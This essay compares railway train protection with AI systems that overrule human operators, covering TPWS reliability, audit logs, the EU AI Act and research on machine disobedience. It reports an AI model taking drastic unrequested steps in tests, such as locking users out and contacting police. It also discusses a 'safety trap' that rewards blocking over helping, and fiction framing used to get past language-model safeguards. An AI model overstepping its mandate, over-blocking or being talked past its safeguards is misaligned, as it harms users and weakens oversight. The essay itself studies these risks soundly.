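British engineers can test reliability more directly. Between 2002 and 2013, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) should have triggered the brakes in 1,770 signals passed at danger (SPADs). It failed to work properly in five of them.

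The Train Protection Strategy Group counted only one of the five as an equipment failure. It excluded the two isolations and the removed fuse. It also excluded a power failure that had left the signal dark, because TPWS is not designed to work at a dark signal. That left one unexplained trackside failure, or 1 in 1,770 (about 0.06%). The industry standard allows 0.1% for the trackside equipment and another 0.1% for the equipment on the train.

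With so few failures, the true failure rate is very uncertain. The table's last column gives the highest true rate that would still produce so few failures at least one time in 20.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any case in which TPWS did not work | 5 | 0.28% | 0.59% |
| An undetected trackside fault | 1 | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| An undetected fault on the train | 0 | 0% | 0.17% |

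Both kinds of equipment may well meet the 0.1% standard, but there were too few SPADs to prove it. Even with no failures, the industry would need about 3,000 of them to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with this much confidence. At the rate they occurred, collecting that many would take 19 years. The group acknowledged that its estimate had little statistical weight.

From maintenance records of trackside faults reported between 2009 and 2014, the group estimated that the trackside equipment was out of action about 0.003% of the time. It estimated 0.01% for the control units on trains, which fail about once in 40,000 hours and are tested about every four hours, limiting how long a fault can stay hidden. But the figure for trains excludes damaged aerials, and an aerial fault led to one of the two isolations.

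The right figure depends on what the auditor wants to know. An engineer choosing equipment needs the rate of hidden faults, but a passenger needs to know how often the protection was missing for any reason, so all five cases count equally. The industry's risk model uses a figure of 2% for how often TPWS fails to protect a train, about seven times the rate for all five cases. Its figure is higher because it also allows for drivers who reset the equipment and carry on, or who isolate it wrongly.

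### Sites that stop trains repeatedly

An auditor can learn little from one automatic stop about whether the driver or the equipment was at fault. Several stops at the same place, involving different drivers, suggest that a loop is misplaced or wrongly set. Network Rail therefore reviews speed restrictions where TPWS stops three or more trains in a year.

That threshold is simple, but it does not account for traffic. Three stops among 500 trains is a rate of 0.6%, while three among 50,000 is 0.006% and may only reflect carelessness by three drivers. Dividing stops by the number of trains, as the American form allows, would identify the worst sites more fairly.

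The count also depends on drivers reporting their stops, and some did not because a report could lead to an investigation and possibly discipline. One British train company began using software to search each train's data recorder for automatic braking, and found a significant number of stops that its drivers had not reported. It then investigated every stop in the same way, using the recorded speed, the position of the loops and a braking calculation, and graded the risk from 1 (most severe) to 4. A driver's error did not automatically lead to discipline. Unreported stops fell almost to zero, and the company found several places where the trackside equipment was badly positioned or set.

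To correct such a site, engineers need to know what equipment is there. A database called TAMAR held the details of every TPWS site during the installation programme, but its use ended with the programme. By 2015 there was no central record that a non-specialist could read. The details survived in signalling plans, and Network Rail intended to build a new central store of equipment information. Staff also often logged a faulty module without noting which of the five types it was, so analysts could not work out which type failed most.

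### When crews switch the protection off

An audit based on interventions can miss isolation, because a machine that is switched off doesn't intervene. A line where crews often isolate the protection may look like one where it rarely needs to act. Two British cases show different ways the checks on isolation can fail.

On 19 September 1997 an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured, according to Rail Engineer. The express's Automatic Warning System (AWS) was not working. The Independent reported soon afterwards that the train's log book listed the AWS as "isolated" when the driver took over at Cardiff, and that the normal procedure was to finish the journey before taking the train out of service. The train also carried automatic train protection, which nobody had switched on.

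If that report was right, the record at Southall was accurate and available, but no one was required to act on it. A court later fined the train company £1.5 million for health and safety failings connected with the crash. Under rules in force by 2009, a driver who had isolated both AWS and TPWS on a line with TPWS could go no faster than 40 mph until another competent person joined the cab. The train could then run at normal speed in clear weather, but only as far as a place named in the company's contingency plan.

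Near Wootton Bassett, in Wiltshire, the record itself was missing. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) describes how a steam locomotive called Tangmere, pulling 13 coaches, ran through a red signal on 7 March 2015:

1. The AWS horn sounded for a temporary speed limit. The driver was leaning out of the cab to see past steam and smoke, and took 4.1 seconds to press the button. The limit was 2.7 seconds, so the brakes came on.
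2. The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller. Instead, the fireman opened a valve that released the brakes, as the driver expected. This also disabled TPWS, which neither of them fully understood.
3. While this was going on, the driver missed a yellow signal, but cancelled its AWS horn within half a second.
4. TPWS detected the train approaching the red signal at 53 mph, where the limit was 45 mph, and called for the brakes. Nothing happened.
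5. The driver saw the red signal and braked, but the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across a junction. Another train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal.

Several safeguards should have revealed that crews were using the valve in this way. A plastic seal was supposed to show whether anyone had opened the valve, but staff did not record the seals' serial numbers and drivers did not check them. The data recorder had a channel for the valve, but the channel had not worked for at least ten months, and the company downloaded the recorder's data only after incidents.

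RAIB found another way to detect the practice. If the recorder showed the brakes releasing while the AWS brake demand was still active, someone must have opened the valve. Data survived for only three earlier days on the main line, and crews had bypassed the AWS braking on two of them. Nobody knew why the company had kept the data from those days, so they may not have been typical. But witnesses also described the practice, and their estimates of how often it happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. RAIB concluded that it had almost certainly become accepted among some of the locomotive's crews.

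The first written account of the incident was also wrong. The driver told the signaller that the previous signal had been green, and the signaller, who had no alarm for signals passed at danger, filled in a form for faulty signalling. Meanwhile the fireman closed the valve again. Without recorded data, the incident might have been classified as a signal fault.

Regular checks might have revealed the underlying problem to the company, which was that drivers could not always hear the horn. The horn was supposed to produce 90 to 95 decibels, but the noise in a similar steam cab reached 91. Crews had complained, and in 2013 maintenance staff moved the horn closer to the driver, but drivers still responded late. Frequent isolation of a system is therefore worth investigating, even when it breaks the rules, because it can be a sign that the system intervenes when it should not or warns people badly.

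Punishing one crew would not have been enough. In October 2015, seven months after the incident, another fireman at the same company bypassed a TPWS brake application near Doncaster to save time.

### Was the intervention needed?

To decide whether an intervention prevented an accident, a reviewer has to judge what the operator would have done without it and whether harm would have followed. The intervention removes the best evidence on both points. If an automated system stops a train, for example, nobody can observe whether the driver would have braked or whether the train would have crashed.

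Recorded data can partly show what would have happened if an automated system had overruled the operator. The steam train at Wootton Bassett needed about 770 metres to stop. Its driver braked roughly 220 metres before the signal, so it ran 550 metres past. TPWS had triggered a brake demand about 350 metres before the signal. If the brakes had come on then, the train would have stopped about 420 metres past the signal, still on part of the junction but clear of the line the other train had used. RAIB concluded that working protection would have made a collision between those two trains impossible.

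TPWS was off that day, so the outcome without it is known. The other train had already gone, and nobody was hurt. If TPWS had stopped the steam train, a reviewer might reasonably have recorded that it prevented a collision, when none would have happened. The intervention would still have been correct, because the driver could not count on a gap of 44 seconds.

It is better to estimate the probability that each intervention prevented an accident, and add up the probabilities, than to give each one a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose positive train control (PTC) stops 200 trains that would otherwise have run past the limit of their authority. At the 1.5% accident rate that Brosseau and colleagues found for such overruns, PTC would have prevented about three accidents. A reviewer who counts every stop as a prevented accident would report 200, while one who counts only the stops where an accident was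 more likely than not might report none.

The choice of reviewer also matters. American railroads judge for themselves which enforcements prevented an accident. A railroad may want to report a high number to show that PTC was worth its cost, but it may also want to report a low one, because each prevented accident may be a mistake by a train crew. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and the form includes no evidence that the FRA could use to correct it. The incentive is simpler for a company that sells an AI system, which benefits from finding that the system's interventions were justified.

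An outside reviewer reduces this problem. After Wootton Bassett, one of RAIB's recommendations was for an external party to review the steam train company's changes to its safety management (RAIB, 2019). A letter from the rail regulator lists that recommendation as implemented (Stewart, 2017). For routine interventions, outsiders could check a random sample, so that the company cannot choose which cases they see. The sample should include occasions when the machine did nothing, or the audit will find false interventions but not missed ones.

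Even an independent reviewer can still be biased by hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought the result had been more predictable than people who didn't know. Reviewers should therefore decide whether the intervention was reasonable using only the information that the machine and the operator had at the time, and learn the outcome afterwards.

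A trial can replace much of this guesswork where the stakes are low enough. The Philadelphia trial of a block on drug orders, for example, had a comparison group of clinicians without the block. A developer can also run a new system without letting it act, and compare what it would have done with what happened. Neither method is acceptable when holding the system back could let a train pass a red signal.

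### A log entry for an AI system

An AI system's records should contain enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct each intervention, even if the law requires less. The system should save the information it used, because an explanation generated afterwards may not describe what produced the decision. It should also record the exact software version, so that an auditor can rerun the case and change one detail at a time. Whenever someone switches the protection off, a separate entry should record who was responsible, why they did it, and when the protection came back on.

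The log entry for each override should stay open long enough to include effects on other people. At Elstow, for example, a faulty Automatic Warning System stopped the first train, and a collision followed. An entry closed when that train stopped would have recorded only a delay.

The invented entry below is for an AI system that can hold a bank customer's payments when they look fraudulent.

| Field | Entry |
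|---|---|
| Mandate | May hold a business payment for up to four hours. May not cancel it. |
| Trigger | Fraud score of 0.91, where holds begin at 0.85. |
| Evidence | Payment of £48,200 to a regular supplier, three times the usual amount. The supplier's account details had changed two days earlier after an email request. Copies of the invoice, email and payment history saved. |
| Action | Held the payment at 10:42 and displayed the reasons to the clerk. |
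| Operator's response | Clerk phoned the supplier on a number already on file, confirmed the new account, and released the payment at 11:20. |
| Outcome | Payment arrived 38 minutes late. Supplier confirmed receipt the next day and reported no loss. Entry closed after 30 days. |
| Software version | Model 4.2 with rule set 17, in use for nine days. |
| Reviewer's verdict | Before seeing the outcome: reasonable, with a 30% chance of fraud and a 50% chance that the clerk would have missed it. After seeing the outcome: false intervention. Third this week involving a genuine change of account, so check whether rule set 17 gives such changes too much weight. Reviewer works for neither the bank's fraud team nor the developer. |

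## How far does the railway case carry over to AI?

A reviewer needs little more than the colour of the signal, the position of the loops and the train's speed to check a stop by the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). The reviewer of the bank's fraud system needed an invoice, an email and a payment history, and still had to guess what the clerk would have done without the system. How easily a reviewer can check a machine's interventions also affects whether it should have the power to intervene.

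### Five features of the railway grant

Train protection has five features that made it reasonable to let a machine overrule a driver:

1. The hazard is measurable. A train's position and speed largely determine whether it can stop before the danger point.
2. The rule is fixed. People wrote it, and an engineer can work out beforehand what the equipment should do at any speed.
3. There is a safe state, because a stopped train is usually safer than one running past a red signal.
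4. The trigger does not depend on the driver's reasoning. Without the signaller's permission, no belief the driver holds about the line ahead makes it right to pass a red signal.
5. The equipment behaves the same way until someone changes it or it breaks, so a test today is good evidence about next month.

The table rates other uses on the same features. The ratings are rough, and individual products will differ.

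| Use | Measurable hazard | Fixed rule | Safe state | Independent trigger | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft autoland | Partly | Mostly | Only after landing | Mostly | Yes |
| Emergency braking in cars | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Until a software update |
| AI veto on a medical treatment | Partly | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
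| General-purpose AI agent | Rarely | No | Sometimes | No | No |

Emergency braking is close to the railway case. Once a car's computer has measured an obstacle's distance and closing speed, it can calculate whether the car will hit it. But the computer first has to recognise the obstacle, often with software trained on examples. A sudden stop in traffic can also cause a different collision.

### The first emergency autoland

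Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button. It can also start by itself, according to The Air Current, for instance after a sustained automatic descent in response to low cabin pressure.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen towards Denver with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure, according to the operator's account in Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time*. Autoland took over and landed the aircraft safely. But AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. They chose to leave the system in control as a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, while Autoland's automated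 messages wrongly reported that they were incapacitated.

The system therefore detected the emergency correctly, but its message about the people on board was false. The error did little harm because the pilots were content with the landing. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that air traffic control had lost contact with the pilot. Controllers had little other information, so the false message could have mattered more.

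One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails a third of the time still has a two-in-three chance of succeeding on its first use. The stronger argument for autoland is that if a lone pilot is unconscious, the aircraft will almost certainly crash without it, so the machine can be much worse than a good pilot and still be worth using. An AI system that overrules a competent person has to meet a higher standard.

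### Treatments and general-purpose agents

The Philadelphia block on drug orders delayed urgent treatment for four patients because its fixed rule took no account of why the clinician wanted the drug. An AI system could read the whole medical record and might recognise some of these exceptions. But unlike with a fixed rule, nobody could work out beforehand which orders it would block.

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many kinds of task. It may have no safe state to fall back on, because stopping halfway through a change to a company's computers can leave them worse off than finishing or never starting would.

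An AI system's behaviour is also harder to keep constant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems that make AI systems harder to oversee than older automation, including opacity, independent action over many steps, and "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate over time. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the software. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's payments may do badly when criminals change their methods.

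Few published systems have been given this kind of authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within restricted limits. Researchers had evaluated one of those two in a user study and the other in interactive test environments. Neither had been through a controlled comparison in live service that measured both recoveries and harmful side effects. The survey covers published research, so companies may have better evidence that they have not released.

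### The cost of always obeying

AI systems may have one advantage over TPWS, which has no information about what a driver is trying to achieve. An AI system may learn enough about its operator's aims to recognise an order as a mistake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this idea mathematically. A person gives a series of orders to a robot that has the same goal. The person knows exactly what the goal is but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to learn the goal from the orders and is allowed to disobey them.

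The researchers proved that a robot that makes the best use of this evidence never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot can get better results than the person's orders would only by sometimes disobeying them.

Suppose a dispatcher tells a delivery van each morning to take route A or route B. One route is always better, and the dispatcher knows which, but gives the wrong order 20% of the time. The van's computer starts with no information about which route is better. It takes the route the dispatcher has ordered more often, or follows the latest order if there is a tie.

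On the third morning, the computer disobeys only if the first two orders agreed and the third differs. This happens 16% of the time, and the computer is right in four-fifths of these cases. It therefore takes the better route 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if it always obeyed. After many mornings, it almost always takes the better route.

Now suppose the computer's model leaves out the van's load. Route A is better on 70% of mornings, but route B is better on the 30% when the van carries chilled food. The dispatcher knows about the load but still makes mistakes 20% of the time. The computer's model treats one route as always better.

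The dispatcher orders route A on 62% of mornings and route B on 38%. The computer soon predicts that A is always the better route, so it classifies every order for B as a mistake. But B is the better route on 63% of the mornings when the dispatcher orders it.

| Situation | Van always obeys | Van learns and may disobey |
|---|---|---|
| One route always better, third morning | 80% right | 90% right |
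| One route always better, after many mornings | 80% right | Nearly 100% right |
| Better route depends on the load, after many mornings | 80% right | 70% right |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters are therefore safer including too much than too little.

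A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In the method that Milli and colleagues tested, the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often the orders match the actions its own model would have produced. If the two differ too often, it continues to obey. The van's computer could use a similar check. The expected error rate is 20%, but the computer's model labels 38% of orders as mistakes, which suggests that the dispatcher knows something the model leaves out.

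Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Their results support both conclusions. A robot can serve people better by sometimes disobeying, but this depends on a nearly complete model of what they want, which is hard to build for most work outside a simulation.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

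Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command that would put their handler in danger, such as stepping in front of a car. Researchers call this "intelligent disobedience". Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be able to do it too, and describes five steps:

1. Keep a standing goal, such as the person's safety.
2. Interpret the immediate order.
3. Infer the plan behind the order.
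4. Check whether the plan conflicts with either goal.
5. Resolve any conflict by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overruling the person.

The last step gives an AI system options that TPWS lacks. A guide robot that expects a dangerous crossing further along the route can propose a different turn now, and may never need to refuse anything. But the earlier steps add ways to go wrong. If a system gets each of the first four steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time.

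Mirsky finds that machines take control from people mostly in navigation, where the goals are clear, the rules well defined and the sensors reliable. Surgery, education and mental health care have more complicated goals and slower feedback. Roughly the same differences separate the top of the table from the bottom.

Mirsky also proposes that research begin where the person and the machine fully share a goal, that the machine's boundaries be clear, and that human designers keep ultimate control. These limits fit poorly with one of Mirsky's own examples, in which a warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area during a fire to remove explosives. If the robot can decide when its boundary no longer applies, the boundary doesn't limit its mandate. It would be safer for the designers to write a fire exception into the mandate and test it.

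Attackers could also exploit an AI system's power to disobey. Mirsky points out that people already get around language models' safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction. Someone could similarly invent an emergency to persuade an AI system to ignore its operator.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog mathematically, as a game in which the handler proposes an action and the guide obeys or refuses. The guide always knows which actions are harmful, but the handler does not. The guide gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action. If a safe route to the goal exists, the two will reach the goal when both use their best strategies.

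The scoring creates what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", a set of situations from which the person can never reach the goal but the guide can keep preventing harm. Because the guide earns a point for each harmful action it blocks, it scores higher by staying in the trap than by getting the person to the goal. A company that judges an AI system by how many dangerous actions it blocks could create the same incentive.

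In the model, the guide also knows perfectly what is harmful. A red signal on a railway comes close to providing that knowledge, but few AI systems have an equivalent. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and that circumstances can change while they act.

Research on teamwork between people and machines tends to favour a more modest role for the machine. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes 14 design rules, including deferring to people and using "the minimum viable technology assertiveness".

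### When the AI is usually right

The case for giving AI more authority is stronger if it makes better decisions than people, and in medical diagnosis it now often does. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On more common emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

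*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, points out that the physicians in the study were generalists, while specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying AI models, so newer models would probably do better. The simulation did not establish whether patients would have better outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

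A separate study included real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of patients the hospital had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI can diagnose many patients better than a generalist with the same recorded information.

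They do not show that the AI should prevail whenever it disagrees with a doctor. Suppose both assess 1,000 emergency patients with the accuracy Microsoft found, and their mistakes are independent. The AI alone is right in 424 cases, and the doctor alone in 94. At this stage the AI would be a good choice to settle disagreements, because it is right in 82% of those 518 cases.

But a hospital can first give the doctor the AI's diagnosis and reasons. Suppose doctors then correct 90% of the mistakes the AI caught but give up 20% of their own correct diagnoses.

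| | Before the doctor sees the AI's reasons | Disagreements that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong | 424 | 42 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 94 | 75 |

The AI is now right in only 36% of the remaining disagreements, even though it is still far more accurate overall than an unaided doctor. Doctors who take its advice reach the right diagnosis in 83% of all cases, compared with 80% for the AI alone, so letting the AI overrule them would make the results worse.

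The conclusion depends on how well doctors use the advice. If they accepted only half of the AI's valid corrections, the AI would be right in 74% of the remaining disagreements, and advised doctors would score only 66%. A hospital therefore needs to measure who is right when a doctor has considered the AI's advice and still disagrees, which average accuracy doesn't show. It also has to weigh the harm from each mistake, since wrongly starting a dangerous treatment may be worse than waiting for another test.

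### When AI alone beats a person with AI

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, studied one reason people use advice badly, which economists call "correlation neglect". If a doctor and an AI system rely on the same X-ray and agree, the doctor may treat their judgments as independent evidence and become too confident.

In the model, the results depend on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has and how precise that information is. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a more precise source has smaller errors. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where the doctor's own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the doctor's.

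| Share of the AI's information the doctor already has | Doctor alone does best | Doctor with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 67% | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the doctor and the AI have mostly different information, keeping both is worthwhile even if the AI is somewhat better. In one of the researchers' examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is about 6.5%. If they use independent evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83%. A hospital could reasonably require both to agree before starting a risky treatment.

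Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. But a person who combined the information perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so better training or displays could delay this. Their model compares average results when the AI's accuracy is known. It doesn't cover an AI that fails unpredictably or pursues a different goal from its operator's.

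Unpredictable failures are hard to rule out by testing. Hornig and Mirsky cite research in which powerful language models did well on standard tests of reasoning about what other people think, but often failed badly after trivial changes to the tasks. Newer models may be steadier, but a machine with authority over people needs to be judged on its consistency. If a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, one successful test is weak evidence about the next case.

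### Wrong goals and shared mistakes

The arguments for disobedience mostly assume that the machine and the operator have the same goal. An AI system learns its behaviour in training, and may learn a goal its developers did not intend. If its goal is wrong, greater ability makes its disobedience more dangerous, because it will be better at achieving that goal.

In tests, AI models have acted against the people they were working for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes scenarios in which users were committing serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a computer's command line and was told to take initiative, it often took drastic steps that nobody had specifically requested, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model could take such steps by mistake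 if it had incomplete or misleading information. A false intervention of this kind would be much harder to undo than an unnecessary brake application.

Another problem is that copies of an AI system can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 bank clerks each wrongly block a payment once every 1,000 days, at unrelated times. Together they make about ten mistakes a day. Now suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system replace them, and every copy wrongly blocks a payment on the same day, once every 10,000 days. The AI makes a tenth as many mistakes over the long run, but they come 10,000 at a time. The bank may be able to correct ten mistakes a day easily but be unable to cope with 10,000 at once.

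Railways also use thousands of identical devices. If a shared fault makes them all apply the brakes, the trains stop, which is disruptive but usually safe. Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same angle-sensor weakness in MCAS, which was far more dangerous because an aircraft can't safely stop in flight.

The speed of a machine's mistakes matters too. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the software. This was not a modern AI system, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the case to separate three parts of the expected loss: the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the size of the harm. Better models reduce the chance of a failure, but giving a machine authority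 to act makes a failure more likely to lead to harm, because its mistakes take effect without a person carrying them out.

Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger human controls, including a switch that could halt trading within five minutes, would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million. The estimate depends on probabilities they assumed. A simpler calculation gives a broadly similar result. At a steady rate of loss, five minutes of trading would have cost about $49 million.

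A bank could apply the same idea to its fraud system by limiting how many payments all the copies together may hold before a person checks them. With a limit of 100, the shared mistake would hold 100 payments instead of 10,000. But the limit would also restrict the system during a real attack on thousands of customers, and staff would have to decide quickly whether to raise it.

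## What do laws and developers' rules allow today?

A bank can set its own limit on how many payments an AI system may hold. On roads and railways, lawmakers have decided how much authority a machine may have over the driver, and they have given car drivers far more power to override it than train drivers have.

### Car drivers can usually overcome the machine

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, assumes that the driver is always in command. Article 13.1 requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki concluded in 2011 that a warning fits this rule fully, because the driver decides how to respond, but that a machine that brakes or steers on its own fits it only partly.

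Governments have since amended the Convention twice. Since 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle moves has been compatible with the driver's duty if it meets international technical rules for vehicles. Other systems are compatible only if the driver can override them or switch them off. The treaty therefore allows a system that the driver cannot override if the technical rules allow it. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to take the place of the driver the Convention requires, but only where national law permits it.

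Technical rules still mostly let drivers overrule the system. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires that drivers be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. EU law also requires that drivers be able to cancel emergency braking. They can switch the system off through a sequence of actions, but it must come back on the next time the car starts.

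A driver's power to cancel emergency braking is of limited use because the braking is over so quickly. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car will already have slowed to about 18 mph, and the vehicle behind may have hit it. Inagaki doubted that a driver could notice such a system's mistake, decide what to do and intervene within a few seconds.

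UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision. The driver can normally take over by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

American regulators have concentrated on whether operators can switch an automated system off. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn that system off, except in police vehicles. The rule doesn't bind anyone yet, and NHTSA has proposed postponing the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to 2031.

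The EU gives cars much less power to overrule drivers on speeding. Every new car sold there since July 2024 has had intelligent speed assistance, which uses road signs or map data to work out the speed limit. Carmakers may have the system respond with a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in power. In every case, drivers must still be able to exceed the limit, and they can switch the system off until they next start the car.

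Railway law is much stricter with drivers than car law is. Britain's 1999 Regulations require equipment that brakes a train when it passes a red signal without authority, whatever the driver believes. The difference is reasonable because a train driver needs the signaller's permission to pass a red signal, and someone else can check whether the driver has it. When a car driver accelerates to override automatic braking, nobody can check in time whether the driver is making a mistake or escaping from a lorry behind. The car's sensors may also be wrong about the obstacle.

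Another reason for leaving authority with drivers is regulators' fear that drivers will stop paying attention, but Inagaki thinks this reason is weaker for emergency systems than for cruise control. Drivers can relax for long periods while cruise control works, but an emergency brake acts for only a few seconds, and few drivers would risk their lives for so little free time. The argument is plausible for a system that acts rarely, but it assumes that drivers weigh the risk, which someone who picks up a phone may not do.

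### Can a machine that overrules people comply with Article 14?

The EU's AI Act applies one set of oversight rules to many fields. Under Article 14, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
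- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The wording of the last two powers leaves room for hard protection, though they seem to forbid it, because the overseer doesn't have to be the person whom the machine overrules. The organisation using the system chooses the overseers, who must have the competence, training and authority for the job. A hospital could let an AI system block a doctor's drug order as long as a pharmacist on duty could lift the block. The doctor would face hard protection, but a person would still control the system.

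Article 14 also sets no time limit for reversing an output. A supervisor can release a payment an hour after a system blocks it, but may be unable to recover one that the system has sent to a criminal. A provider will therefore find it easier to justify a machine that delays an action than one that takes an irreversible step.

In some cases no person could act in time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Where relevant, however, the Act calls for built-in limits that the system cannot remove by itself. An automatic action that takes a fraction of a second could probably comply if people set its limits beforehand and could shut the system down afterwards.

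A system that nobody could stop would almost certainly break the rule. A system would probably also break it if its overseer formally had the power to stop it but could not use that power in practice. At Shady Grove, the controllers could speak to the train's operator but believed they would be punished for authorising manual driving. A hospital would have the same problem if it gave its pharmacists a release button and disciplined them for using it.

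The stop button is also harder to design for a machine that protects people. Stopping an AI system that screens payments could mean releasing every payment or freezing them all, and either can do harm. The provider has to decide in advance which is the safe state. No court has yet had to rule on these questions, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Where the Act applies, and when

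Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to most of the machines in which regulators have already dealt with this problem. The Train Protection and Warning System follows rules written entirely by people, so it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. An AI safety component in a train or car can be high-risk, but the Act leaves its regulation to the EU's existing rail and vehicle laws. When the European Commission writes new technical rules on AI under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account, which is a weaker duty than applying them.

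An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Start date |
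|---|---|---|
| TPWS | No, because it follows fixed rules | None |
| AI that brakes a train or car | No, because rail and vehicle laws cover it | Depends on future technical rules |
| AI safety component in road traffic management | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that blocks drug orders | Probably, if it is a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that holds suspicious payments | Probably not, because the list does not cover fraud detection | None |

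The EU AI Act's coverage is uneven. It covers AI systems that manage traffic lights but doesn't directly cover those that brake cars. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, would probably not protect a bank's customers if an AI system wrongly froze their payments, although banking and data protection law might.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, monitor the system and follow its performance after sale. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

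Keeping data for six months would have been an improvement in the case of the steam locomotive at Wootton Bassett, where very little earlier data survived. But six months is too short for some useful checks, such as Network Rail's yearly count of TPWS stops at each speed restriction.

The Act lists what each record must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Providers of other systems could log every time the system blocked someone without logging how that person responded or whether the block was justified. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, but a false intervention that only wastes time would not count as one, so they may not report the most common errors to anyone outside the company.

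### Refusing and overruling

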